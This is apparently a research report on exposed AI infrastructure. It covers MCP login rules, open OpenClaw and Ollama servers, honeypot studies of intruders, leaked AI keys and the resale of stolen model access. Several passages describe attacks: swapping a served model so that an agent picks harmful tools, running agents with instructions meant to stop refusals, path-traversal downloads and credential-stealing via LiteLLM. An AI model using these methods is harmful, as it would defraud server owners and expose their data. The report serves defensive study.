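The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol separated the MCP server, which checks tokens, from the login service that issues them. It also required clients to name the server each token is for, so that a malicious server can't collect tokens that work elsewhere. The November 2025 version let clients request permissions a few at a time. According to Zhou and colleagues, it also preferred that applications publish a document about themselves at a web address they control, and kept self-registration mainly as a fallback.

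The current version of the Model Context Protocol came out on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists self-registration as deprecated, so new software shouldn't adopt it and a later version may remove it. If a reply names the login service that sent it, clients must also check that name, which guards against an attacker who tricks them into confusing two services. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) presents these changes as a hardening of the login rules, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still opens by calling authorization optional.

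There is a reasonable case for making login optional, since some servers are public by design and others never connect to a network. But the same exemption covers a server that holds the password to a company's customer records. Five versions in twenty months have improved login for operators who add it, but it is still optional.

Padilla blames the default setup more than the operators. The standard way to create a new server for network use produces one without a login, and hosting platforms then give it a public address with no check of their own. Much as with Ollama in a container, the operator has to notice that the login is missing.

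### Why old servers linger

Servers that are already running don't get a new version of the protocol until someone updates them, and owners have little reason to update a server that still works. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 version.

The Censys scan three months later seems to show a much longer lag. The March 2025 version was reported by 89.4% of services, and the original version, which had no login rules, by 8.3%. Only 1.7% reported either of the two newer versions. Censys called March 2025 the latest version, though both newer ones were already out.

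That mistake may have affected the result. In the opening handshake of those versions, the client proposes a version, and a server that supports it must answer with the same version even if it supports newer ones. If the Censys scanner proposed March 2025, fully updated servers would have answered March 2025. The 8.3% figure is more reliable, since a server that answered such a proposal with the original version probably supported nothing newer.

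The July 2026 version is the first with a formal policy on retiring old features, which stay for at least twelve months after deprecation. This protects operators from sudden breakage, but it also means that self-registration can remain in the protocol until at least July 2027. The version also removed the opening handshake, so existing clients and servers need changes before they can use the new version. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the protocol's developer kits at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year, so a lot of software needs updating.

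Researchers will also have to update their scanners, because Zhou and colleagues, Padilla and Censys all identified servers by that handshake. A scanner that sends only the old handshake will miss servers that support only the new version, so the next counts could fall even if the number of servers rises.

### OpenClaw's gateway

An open agent gateway can give a stranger more access than a single tool server does, because it leads to every tool the agent has. The best-documented case is OpenClaw, a free personal assistant by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, which was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot until January 2026. It runs on the user's own machine and can connect to email, calendars, smart-home devices and food delivery.

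*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Silas Cutler of Censys, traces OpenClaw's growth from about 1,000 exposed copies to 21,639 in under a week, up to 31 January 2026. Cutler found them by the title of the control panel's web page. Most of the panels counted required a token before a visitor could see or do anything.

According to Cutler, OpenClaw listens only on the local machine by default, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. The operators in the count had therefore overridden the default or installed it in a way that did. Alibaba Cloud hosted at least 30% of the panels. Cutler suspects this share is inflated, because many operators elsewhere reportedly use a Cloudflare relay service that hides their machines from scanners.

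Later counts vary widely. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other companies' security, had found more than 40,000 exposed copies of OpenClaw. A second news report, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, gives more than 135,000 from the same company. SecurityScorecard's total kept growing during the research, so it is probably a cumulative count.

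CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) cites a Censys count of 63,070 live copies on 31 March. It describes this as a sharp fall from the February peak and partly credits public warnings and operators who changed their setups. That may be right, but the count is also about three times what Censys found in January. The January search looked for panels titled with the project's two old names, so it would have missed any copy already using the new one. The March figure is in the same range as the 54,000 or more control panels that Sabin reported, and these two are the most plausible estimates of how many were online at one time.

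The token page also offered less protection than it appeared to. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a fault in all OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.2. If a new device's connection request contained a token, the gateway skipped its check of the device's identity without first checking that the token was valid. In some setups, an attacker with no approved device could have gained an operator's powers. OpenClaw numbers its versions by date, so the copies that Censys counted on 31 January would all have predated the fix.

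The project closed another gap in version 2026.2.21. GCVE's *CVE-2026-32045* (2026) describes how parts of the gateway had accepted a connection through Tailscale, a private-network service, in place of the token or password. An attacker already had to be on a trusted network, so the flaw was less serious for a gateway on the open internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no known exploitation of either flaw as of March 2026. The fixes protect only the operators who installed them, and a count of control panels doesn't distinguish patched gateways from unpatched ones.

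Some agent-building platforms have a riskier default than OpenClaw, which requires a token even when an operator exposes it by accident. Langflow, a free program for assembling agents from blocks on a screen, has shipped with automatic login switched on, which makes anyone who opens the page an administrator without a password. This is convenient for one developer on a laptop, but if the developer copies the same setup to a rented machine with a public address, any visitor can change the agents and use the services connected to them. To prevent this, the operator has to know about the automatic login and turn it off.

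## What happens to a model server left open?

Strangers usually find an open model server within hours. Most of them only ask which models it holds, but a small minority try to use the models, change them or take over the machine. Most of the evidence comes from honeypots (decoy servers), but some comes from real machines. In a scan on 10 November 2026, Rapid7 found signs of strangers on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers, or 54.8%.

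### Four sets of decoys

Elzer and colleagues placed two decoys with a cloud company in Frankfurt and two on a university network, and ran them for 84 days from 29 June 2026. In each place, one decoy gave fixed replies, and the other was more convincing because it remembered each visitor's changes to the model list and could answer simple sums. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran a single machine that imitated 14 AI services for eight weeks between May and July. They present the results as a test of their software and make no claim about the internet as a whole.

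Two companies have published results from their own decoys. GreyNoise, which sells data about internet attacks, covers four months of traffic to Ollama decoys in *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys launched in late October 2026 by Vectoral, which sells fraud detection. Some imitated Ollama or vLLM, and others imitated LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many AI providers and holds the keys to their services.

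| Who ran the decoys | Decoys and period | What they recorded | Distinct addresses | Requests per decoy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues | 4, for 84 days, June–September 2026 | 290,887 requests | 2,793 | About 870 |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | 1, for eight weeks, May–July 2026 | 24,192 requests | 2,342 | About 430 |
| Lenhard | 14, for four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests | 11,312 | About 1,090 |
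| GreyNoise | Number not published, October 2025–January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Not published | Unknown |

Request totals are a poor measure of how many people are interested, because a single address can send thousands of requests. One address sent 63,690 requests to one of the four decoys that Elzer and colleagues ran, more than a fifth of all the requests the four recorded. The typical visitor to a decoy sent two or three. On the GreyNoise decoys, two addresses produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days, or 88% of the four-month total.

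The totals also depend on how a decoy behaves. In the 84-day study, the two simple decoys received 203,303 requests and the two convincing ones received 87,584, even though nearly the same number of addresses contacted each pair. Elzer and colleagues link the extra traffic to automated programs that kept retrying. Counting addresses avoids most of this distortion, but one person can use many addresses.

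### Discovery and the model list

If the boat-parts firm's rented machine goes online one morning with Ollama open to the internet, the first visitors will probably arrive that day. Hammouchi and Lenzini saw the first probes within hours, without advertising their machine anywhere. Lenhard recorded the first malicious request within five hours, and within a week 700 to 1,000 addresses a day were visiting the 14 decoys. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an independent researcher's decoy that also attracted probes within hours. Lenhard concludes that scanners find such servers "within minutes", but the five-hour figure does not support this unless harmless scanners came first.

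A visitor who doesn't know what is running on the machine can request its front page or version number. Many seem to know already, since only 1,072 of the 2,793 addresses in the 84-day study requested the front page. Elzer and colleagues suggest that some visitors had found the decoys through a search engine such as Shodan, that some used different addresses for different steps, and that others skipped the front page.

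Next the visitor asks for the list of models and details such as their size or whether one is loaded in memory. These requests and the version checks made up 79% of the traffic in the 84-day study. Lenhard's figure for a similar category was 76.5%. *Scanning for AI*, by Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that secures AI agents, reports the same pattern on decoys that ran from February to June 2026, where hundreds of addresses checked whether the servers were running and which models they held.

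A visitor can tell from the inventory what the server is worth. In the Ollama part of their decoy, Hammouchi and Lenzini found that visitors mostly named models small enough to run on a home graphics card, such as versions of Llama and Qwen. They take this as a sign that visitors want cheap computing power wherever they can get it, but note that anyone looking for Ollama already expects small models.

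GreyNoise believes the two addresses behind most of its traffic were instead looking for badly configured relays that would pass a stranger's question to a paid account. They tried more than 73 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that an ordinary Ollama server can't run. If the boat-parts firm had put an open LiteLLM relay in front of its commercial account, it would be billed for the strangers' questions.

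### The test question

A list of models doesn't prove that any of them works, so some visitors ask a question whose answer they can check. Arithmetic made up about 60% of the 52,994 prompts that Elzer and colleagues received through Ollama's main question function. Others asked the model to repeat a phrase or reverse a random string of letters. Lenhard found that the most common test was a riddle about a farmer's sheep. Its numbers changed each time, so a decoy with a stored answer would get it wrong. One client sent the same multiplication 6,408 times.

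At least 1,013 of the 2,793 addresses in the 84-day study (36%) asked for output, compared with only about 6% on Lenhard's decoys. The difference may be because more of Lenhard's visitors weren't looking for a model server. His decoys also received attacks on WordPress and Fortinet products, neither of which they imitated, and other traffic that any web server gets. The decoys in the 84-day study used only Ollama's standard port, where most visitors are presumably looking for Ollama.

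Decoys that fail a test of whether they can reason probably lose their most capable visitors. Hammouchi and Lenzini expected only a small minority to run such a test, and they accepted losing those visitors in return for a decoy that never runs anything. The later studies suggest this loss is larger than they assumed. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy recorded no multi-step use of tools in eight weeks. They attribute this to the limits of the decoy and its short run, since a visitor able to run such an attack can also notice that the replies are canned.

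### Using the models

Some visitors go on to use the models. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who connected their own software to Ollama and LiteLLM decoys between March and May 2026. Two were running automated programs that test systems for weaknesses, and the third was running a coding agent with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing requests. Such programs break an attack into steps and use a model to decide what to do at each one. The operators kept the programs on their own machines and tried to use the decoys only for their models.

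Sysdig, a cloud security company, found the same arrangement with an open Ollama server in 2026. The attacker checked that the server answered and then pointed an attack tool at it, without exploiting any software flaw. Sysdig explains the appeal of an open server by comparing it with a stolen key to a commercial model. The commercial provider limits how fast a customer can send requests and bills for each one, so the key's owner or the provider may notice the misuse. An open server has no quota or billing. Anyone who traced such an attack through its model would find the boat-parts firm's machine.

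Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use their decoys to attack third parties, but this is weak evidence that such use is rare, because decoys without a model can't give useful answers. They did record 172 requests that told the model to present itself as a different, more capable model. Someone planning to resell access to a small model as access to a better one would have a reason to do this.

### Changing the models

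Elzer and colleagues counted 3,983 attempts to add, upload or delete models, about 1.4% of all requests. Of these, 3,832 were attempts to download a model onto the decoy, and they came from only 45 addresses. More than half of the download attempts were for models that probably don't exist, which tests whether the server accepts commands without adding anything to it. Another 501 were for "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests.

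Visitors tampered more with the decoys that responded convincingly. About 95% of the download attempts went to the two decoys that kept track of changes, and almost all of these went to a single cloud decoy. So few addresses were involved that one or two persistent visitors could account for the difference. But if the pattern is general, decoys with fixed replies understate how much tampering real servers attract.

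A smaller group of requests tried to create new models. In 29 of them, the visitor gave the new model the name of an existing official one, so the owner could run the altered version by mistake. Another 27 planted a note asking for Bitcoin, and five created a character that tried to recruit students for a supposed research institute. Lenhard also saw attempts to replace the model that a decoy served, and considers them the most novel attack in the data.

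A replaced model can do damage beyond the model server, because the model picks the tools that an agent uses. A stranger who controls its answers could have the boat-parts firm's agent look up customer records or run a harmful command on an employee's computer. Closing the firm's MCP server to the internet would not stop these requests, because they would come from the firm's own agent. The swaps that Lenhard saw could have led to this, but the decoys had no agents connected to them, so they could not show whether it would have worked.

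### Attempts to take over the machine

Some visitors target the computer that the model runs on. Decoys run by Elzer and colleagues received 55 download requests with a file path in place of a model name, and some of the paths led to cloud passwords or private login keys. About 40 requests in Lenhard's data were attempts to build a model from a system file, such as the one that stores passwords. If a server accepted such a request, the visitor might be able to read the file. Other visitors sent commands to install software that mines cryptocurrency, which uses the owner's electricity and hardware to earn money for the attacker.

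Akamai, which protects websites and networks, analysed one such program after an attack on its own decoy. The program posed as normal system activity, opened a back door for later commands and could install a cryptocurrency miner. It had the same rights on the machine as the account that ran Ollama, so an intruder gets full control if that account is an administrator. Giving Ollama its own account with few rights limits what an intruder can do.

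Hammouchi and Lenzini captured the most developed example, a program for stealing passwords and keys. It arrived in 601 requests from three addresses, sent to the part of their decoy that imitated LiteLLM. LiteLLM has a function that tests new MCP servers. If the MCP server is a program on the same machine, LiteLLM starts it with whatever command the request contains, so a stranger who can reach that function can start any program.

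The program would have searched the machine for about 80 kinds of secret, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and the main cloud companies. It would also have tried to use the machine's cloud identity to open its owner's password stores. LiteLLM would then have returned the results disguised as an MCP server's list of tools. Many companies look for theft by watching for unexpected outgoing connections, which this method doesn't make. A second version with more targets arrived three days after the first, so somebody was still developing it.

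The decoy ran none of this code, so the study can't show how many real LiteLLM servers would have run it. The 601 requests also don't mean that such attacks are common, since they came from three addresses that apparently shared one tool.

### Researchers in the logs

Some visitors to a decoy are legitimate scanners. Search engines such as Shodan and Censys send the same requests for versions and model lists that attackers send first. Hammouchi and Lenzini report that known scanning services made up a substantial share of the addresses they saw, and that 71% of all addresses sent only one request.

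A test question doesn't prove that the sender is an attacker either. Censys and Hou and colleagues both sent questions to the models they found, and any decoy among their targets would have recorded an unauthorised attempt to use a model. Padilla called tools on open MCP servers to look for flaws, which would have looked even more like an attack.

Researchers also tamper with open servers, though tampering is harder to explain as research. In one of the two campaigns that GreyNoise describes, visitors told decoy servers to download a model from an address that records incoming connections. If a server connected, the visitor knew that it followed a stranger's instructions and could reach other machines. GreyNoise judged that the senders were "probably" security researchers or people seeking the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model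 Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports more of the same campaign in spring 2026 and attributes it to threat actors. Both companies saw the same technique, and a single request isn't enough to tell which of them is right.

GreyNoise is more confident about the two addresses that tried 73 models, because its sensors had recorded attacks from both that exploited more than 200 software flaws elsewhere. This is good evidence that somebody has used those addresses to attack computers, but weaker evidence about who sent the questions to the decoys, because hosting companies rent the same address to one customer after another.

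Some of the remaining traffic has nothing to do with AI. In Lenhard's data, 7.5% of requests searched for stray passwords and configuration files, and another 6.4% tried to exploit or misuse software that the decoys didn't imitate. Kaspersky reports that the independent researcher's decoy received 113,000 requests in one month, of which only 23% were aimed at AI systems. The researcher counted 175 attempts to hijack the model in the final week.

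The reports can also be misleading. Lenhard's text gives 2,161 as the number of requests that looked for MCP servers, but the accompanying table gives it as the number of addresses. The table must be right, because it also puts these requests at 1.4% of the total, or nearly 6,000 requests.

For these reasons, headline totals such as 91,403 "attack sessions" aren't counts of attacks. The best indicator of hostile interest is the much smaller number of visitors who did something that scanning doesn't require. On Lenhard's decoys, visitors from 342 of 11,312 addresses tried to tamper with models or administrator functions.

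### Traces on real servers

Decoys can't show how many real operators have had such visitors. Rapid7 looked for evidence of this in the model lists of real servers. When a stranger downloads or creates a model on an Ollama server, its name stays on the list until somebody deletes it, and an open server shows the list to everyone. Cornelißen gives the number of servers with each kind of trace:

| Trace in the model list | Servers |
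|---|---|
| Names that look like markers, some containing the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models downloaded from a bare numerical address | 1,817 |
| Models from free relay services or throwaway download sites | 1,721 |
| Models named after GPT-4o, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus | 1,190 |
| Names containing disguised file paths | 55 |

These counts add up to far more than 4,209 because many servers had several kinds of trace. The markers probably work like the callbacks on the decoys. A visitor asks the server to fetch a tiny model, and if it does, the visitor knows that the server accepts commands. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had apparently not checked the list of models since then, or had not recognised what they saw.

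The 54.8% could be too high for several reasons. Researchers as well as attackers leave markers. Some of the servers may be decoys, which collect such traces by design, and Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* cites Rapid7's warning that counts of exposed servers should leave out likely decoys. Owners may also have created some of the suspicious names. Some programs require a model called "gpt-4o", for example, and copying a small model under that name is an easy workaround. Even so, the markers alone appeared on 3,091 servers, or 40%, so removing every GPT and Claude name would still leave a large share.

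The figure could also be too low, because Rapid7's method detects only changes to the model list. It misses the simplest form of LLMjacking, in which a stranger just sends prompts to the model. A careful intruder who does add an entry to the list can also delete it afterwards. The attackers whom Zenity Labs and Sysdig caught using open servers to supply the model for a hacking tool would not have needed to change the list.

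A handful of campaigns could have marked thousands of servers, so a high share of marked servers doesn't imply many attackers. In the 84-day study, 45 addresses made all the download attempts on the decoys. A mark also doesn't show that the server's owner lost anything. The scan didn't establish that anyone had stolen data, even from the 55 servers with disguised file paths.

The owners may face a bill, though. About 79% of the servers listed at least one "cloud" model, which runs on Ollama's paid service and not on the server itself. If the owner has signed the server in to an Ollama account, strangers can use that account through the open server without seeing its key. Rapid7 didn't check how many servers were signed in, and Ransomfeed notes that it found no successful misuse of a subscription. Strangers may have added some of these cloud models, since visitors to the 84-day decoys tried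 to download cloud models 282 times. They also sent more than 9,600 prompts to cloud models.

### What software flaws add

A stranger can use all of Ollama's normal functions on an open server, even if its software is fully up to date. A flaw in the software also lets the stranger do things that no user was meant to be able to do.

According to Cornelißen, the memory leak CVE-2026-7482 let strangers read parts of Ollama's memory in versions before 0.17.1. A model server's memory holds whatever it is working on, which can include users' questions, documents they paste in and passwords the server received at startup. At the boat-parts firm, a stranger might read the supplier documents that staff chose not to send to an outside company.

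The leak is dangerous mainly on open servers, because an attacker would first have to get into a protected one some other way. Requiring a login would block most attackers even if the owner never installed the update.

A flaw can also let an attacker take control of the computer through a download request. An older Ollama flaw, Probllama (CVE-2024-37032), let a stranger use a specially prepared model to reach files outside Ollama's folder. Hammouchi and Lenzini note that where Ollama ran with administrator rights and accepted outside connections, attackers gained those rights too. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 found 55 servers with traces that resemble attempts to use it in November 2026. Rapid7 doesn't know which versions the servers were running, so it is unclear whether any attempts worked. Some of the servers may have been vulnerable, since some that LeakIX counted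 in February still had a serious flaw from 2024.

Attackers don't always check a server's software version first. Elzer and colleagues published a series of requests from one address at a Russian internet provider. Each attempt was labelled with the number of a flaw, but some of the numbers belonged to unrelated software or to no known flaw. The labels also appear to contain clock times, which would put eight of the attempts within about eight seconds on 18 September 2026. A script that tries everything takes almost no effort to run, so owners can't rely on being too small or obscure to be attacked.

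Even an operator who installs updates has to do so before attackers start using the flaw. Publishing a fix helps attackers find the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program like Ollama. Attackers who already keep lists of open servers, as GreyNoise thinks the people behind the two busy addresses do, don't need to search for targets. They only need to write a working attack, which could take only hours for a simple flaw.

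The decoy studies didn't time this interval, but they put some limits on it. GreyNoise lists React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software that became public in December 2025, among those the two addresses had already exploited. Its report covers traffic up to January 2026, so they probably began exploiting the flaw within weeks at most. One of the attempts on 18 September tried to plant a lasting instruction in a model, which the NemoClaw flaw reported by The Hacker News in August also makes possible. A hobbyist who updates Ollama every few months would be too late in either case.

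Updates can't fix every weakness, because several of the worst attacks used the software as designed. The program that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured relied on LiteLLM's ordinary connection test and matched no single known flaw at the time. The US vulnerability database lists Ollama's lack of a login as CVE-2025-63389, but Ollama's maintainers consider the omission deliberate.

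## How do AI keys leak, and what is stolen AI access used for?

AI keys usually leak when a developer publishes a file with the key still in it, a website sends the key to every visitor, or malware copies it from a laptop. Whoever finds a working key can sell access to it, and the provider bills the key's owner. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, says these charges reached $1 million at some organisations in 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). Criminals also use stolen access to attack other computers, but there is less evidence of that, and most of it comes from decoys.

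### Four ways a key gets out

The largest body of data is about public code. GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share their work, keeps the earlier versions of a project. If an employee of the boat-parts firm uploads the customer-reply script and deletes the key an hour later, anyone can still find the key in the older version. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in public GitHub code in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. A secret is any password, key or token that a program uses to log in. GitGuardian sells tools that search for leaked secrets.

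Some keys end up in public code because quick-start guides for popular MCP servers often show the key written directly in a configuration file, which people then upload with the rest of the project. AI coding tools also added to the problem for a while. In 2025, 3.2% of the changes that developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes, though the two rates were about the same by December.

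Websites are the second channel. If a site's chat window calls an AI provider directly from the visitor's browser, the page has to contain the key, where any visitor can find it. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, examined the landing pages of about 10 million websites as they loaded in September 2025 and tested anything that looked like a key for one of 14 services. They found 1,748 working credentials, including 181 OpenAI keys on 256 sites. Many developers had probably not seen the key in the page. Of the credentials in JavaScript, the language that browsers run, 62% were in bundles that an automatic tool had assembled just before publication, so a search of the developers' own files would have missed them. Other researchers have found keys in mobile apps, browser extensions and container images.

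Malware steals keys from the machines where people use them. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes infostealers, programs that can arrive inside a fake copy of a popular game and copy API keys from the browser. They also copy session tokens, which keep a user logged in, so a thief can enter the account without a password. In November 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud 2 also stole keys, through infected packages of ready-made JavaScript code. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines. More than half were automated build machines, which assemble and test a company's software and where few people would notice anything odd.

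The last channel is a break-in at a server that holds keys for its own use. The password-stealing program that Hammouchi and Lenzini caught in their decoy was meant to steal such keys. Keys can also leak without a break-in if a storage server is left open. GitGuardian examined thousands of code repositories and container registries that companies ran themselves and had left open, and found 80,000 credentials, about 10,000 of which worked.

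### How many leaked keys work?

A key that its owner has cancelled is harmless, so the headline counts overstate the supply. Three of the studies tested what they found:

| Where they looked | Secrets found | Secrets that worked | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP configuration files on GitHub, 2025 | 24,008, of all kinds | 2,117 (9%) | GitGuardian |
| About 10 million websites, September 2025 | 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys | 181 (17%) | Demir and colleagues |
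| 6,943 infected machines, November 2025 | 33,185, of all kinds | At least 3,760 (11%) | GitGuardian |

If the AI secrets on GitHub worked at similar rates, between about 110,000 and 220,000 of the 1,275,105 would have been usable. This is a rough guess, since the rates come from other places and mostly from other kinds of secret. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions against treating such a company's figure as a census, because it depends on which kinds of key the search can recognise and how the company handles duplicates.

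The 81% growth in leaked AI secrets partly reflects more activity on GitHub. Public changes there rose by 43% in 2025, so AI secrets per change rose by only about 27%. GitGuardian also added 105 new detectors that year, many of them for AI services, so some of the remaining growth is probably older kinds of leak that it can now identify.

GitGuardian reports that more than 64% of the leaked secrets confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. That figure covers secrets of all kinds, and few people had AI keys to leak in 2022. Owners also have more reason to cancel a leaked AI key than a forgotten database password, because thieves can run up a bill on the key.

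### Why a careful firm can still lose a key

Even if the boat-parts firm keeps its key out of its code and website, the key could still leak through other people who handle it. GitGuardian connected 1,834 serious leaks to developers associated with 13 consulting firms, which hold credentials for many clients. Online services that store customers' keys are another risk. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes how Hugging Face, which hosts models and AI applications, detected unauthorised access in 2024 to secrets that its users had stored there. Users could have been exposed even if they had handled keys correctly in their own code.

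Staff can also give access away without knowing it. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a group that set up a fake page for joining a community of AI users. Visitors followed instructions to paste in data that contained a live access token, which let the group in without a password or the second login step that many companies require.

A firm can be billed for AI services it never used. According to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), several of Mandiant's clients had never enabled the AI services that intruders used. The intruders had stolen credentials for ordinary cloud accounts and enabled the services themselves. Owners who don't use AI services have little reason to watch for AI charges.

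Large organisations leak credentials too. Demir and colleagues found a bank's cloud credentials in a file that any visitor to its site could read, and regulators class that bank as important to the whole financial system. Most leaks in sites' own files were on less popular websites, but this doesn't show that small firms are more careless, because most websites are unpopular.

### From a found key to a paying customer

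Sysdig first described LLMjacking in May 2024. Wiz's *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation* describes an early case. The attackers used a known flaw in Laravel, a popular toolkit for building websites, to break into a server its owner had not updated. They copied cloud credentials from the server and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through the owner's account. In some incidents, attackers ran a script that checked whether stolen credentials worked and which AI services they opened, without sending any model a question. Wiz thinks they did this to avoid notice.

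Thieves still test keys quietly. *The Rise of LLMjacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026) describes one group that collected keys from public GitHub projects and tried each with a request too small to trigger the victim's alarms. An owner who reviews only large charges would notice nothing until the real use began.

A buyer who got the key itself could use it up or resell it, so sellers put many keys behind a relay. This server takes a customer's request, attaches one of the keys and sends the request to the AI provider. The customer gets an account with the relay and never sees a key. When a provider cancels one key, the relay switches to another. Google calls these services "LLM Mixers" and reports that different groups tend to do the break-ins and the selling. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls them "transfer stations",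 the Chinese market's term, and has handled cases in which thieves loaded exposed credentials into a relay within minutes.

Open servers can supply the same trade. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a campaign that their company, Pillar Security, saw on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. A network of machines scanned for open model servers and MCP servers. Two to eight hours later, on average, other machines tested the servers these scans found, checking which models each one offered and how good the answers were. Pillar linked the testing machines to an online marketplace that offered access to more than 30 AI providers at 40–60% below list price.

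Pillar's total of 35,000 attack sessions includes a separate search for MCP servers, so that campaign accounts for only part of it. Pillar attributes the search to somebody else, and it made up 60% of the traffic by late January. Pillar showed that machines tied to the marketplace tested open servers, but it could not tell from decoys whether the marketplace later sold access to real ones. The marketplace also offered commercial models, which an ordinary Ollama server could not have supplied. For those, the seller would have needed open relays with paid accounts behind them, stolen keys, or some other source.

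### Who sells access and who buys it

Pillar calls Bizarre Bazaar the first such campaign with a commercial marketplace to be traced to a named actor, though Microsoft arguably traced one a year earlier, at least for stolen keys. Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services including Microsoft's own, and sold the access with instructions for getting around the safety rules. Some customers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Buyers like these have a reason besides price to use someone else's account, because the provider would close their own.

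Most of the trade seems more mundane. Sysdig found in 2024 that buyers included people banned by AI companies and people in sanctioned countries. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that misstate which model they provide, lists regional blocks and high prices as the main reasons researchers and students use them. Unit 42 adds that rival states can use such services to train and refine their own models for a fraction of the usual cost.

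Lenhard's employer, Vectoral, published an investigation of this relay market in the summer of 2026. Lenhard later described it as being about stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. In a summary of the investigation, the software developer Willison (2026) gives more weight to free trials, customer-support chatbots that anyone can use, and stolen payment cards. Willison links to the main source, a single thread on a Chinese-language forum. The thread is good evidence of how sellers get their access, but it can't establish what share of the market runs on stolen keys.

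Other research suggests that much of the supply involves no stolen key. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 free projects on GitHub that turn the free version of an AI service into something other programs can call, 93% of them created in 2026. One makes the support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle answer coding questions. The projects describe 1,588 routes to a free model, and 304 of those can switch between several accounts to get around the limit on each. The count leaves out tools that rely only on paid accounts, and nobody knows how much traffic the projects carry. Okta found that sellers also collect and resell sign-up bonuses and credits meant for start-ups, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*.

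A relay called Jet Night sold unlimited use of what it said were the most advanced models for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google concluded from the gap that the service could only make a profit with stolen keys. The price alone is weak evidence, because free credits and fake accounts could also support a discount, but Google had also traced stolen keys to the service. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had found the intrusion and cancelled their keys.

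Buyers also take risks, because the relay's owner can read everything that passes through it, including code and customer data, and can send a request to a cheaper model than the one the buyer chose. If the boat-parts firm's web developer used a relay to save money, the firm's data could leak without anyone stealing a key.

### One bill, worked through

AI providers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, and charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Prices differ widely between models. For example, a model might cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written.

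Suppose a relay uses the boat-parts firm's key to send one request a second. Each request contains 20,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, a modest size for a coding agent, which resends much of its working material at every step. The input costs 10 cents and the output 2.5 cents, or 12.5 cents per request. After a day, or 86,400 requests, the firm owes $10,800.

At Jet Night's price of $60 a month, each of the relay's customers pays about $2 a day. If a customer makes 300 requests a day, one request a second serves 288 customers, who together pay $576 a day. The victim's bill is nearly 19 times the seller's revenue. The seller can charge so little because the victim pays for the tokens.

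Several of these numbers could be wrong without changing the result much. Many providers charge less for text that a customer sends repeatedly, which could lower the bill a good deal. A small account may also reach a usage limit before the day ends, although Unit 42 notes that many providers set no limit and add up the usage at the end of the billing period.

In the actual Jet Night case, one supplier of stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second, and left the victim owing nearly $1 million, or just under $2 a call. At the illustrative prices, $2 pays for a model to read 400,000 tokens, the length of several novels. So the calls were either very long, as they can be when an agent has worked on something for hours, or went to a model that cost much more. With the smaller requests in the boat-parts example, 500,000 calls would have cost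 $62,500. About 16,700 Jet Night customers would together pay $1 million for a month.

Estimates of the losses from stolen AI access have held up fairly well. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* calculated in 2024 that a victim could lose over $100,000 a day if thieves used the most expensive model then available. Two years later, Google's Mandiant saw charges above $100,000 in a single day. Unit 42 also reports bills of nearly $1 million, but its cases and Google's may overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together.

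These are the worst bills, not typical ones. Companies that hire Mandiant or Unit 42 tend to be large and to have noticed a large loss, and accounts with high usage limits can run up higher bills. Nobody has published a distribution of losses that includes small firms. Unit 42 warns that victims are unlikely to get the money back and that such a bill could bankrupt a small business, but it gives no example of a bankruptcy. Most firms of fifteen people could survive losing $10,800 a day for a few days, but perhaps not for a month.

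### Attacks that run on somebody else's model

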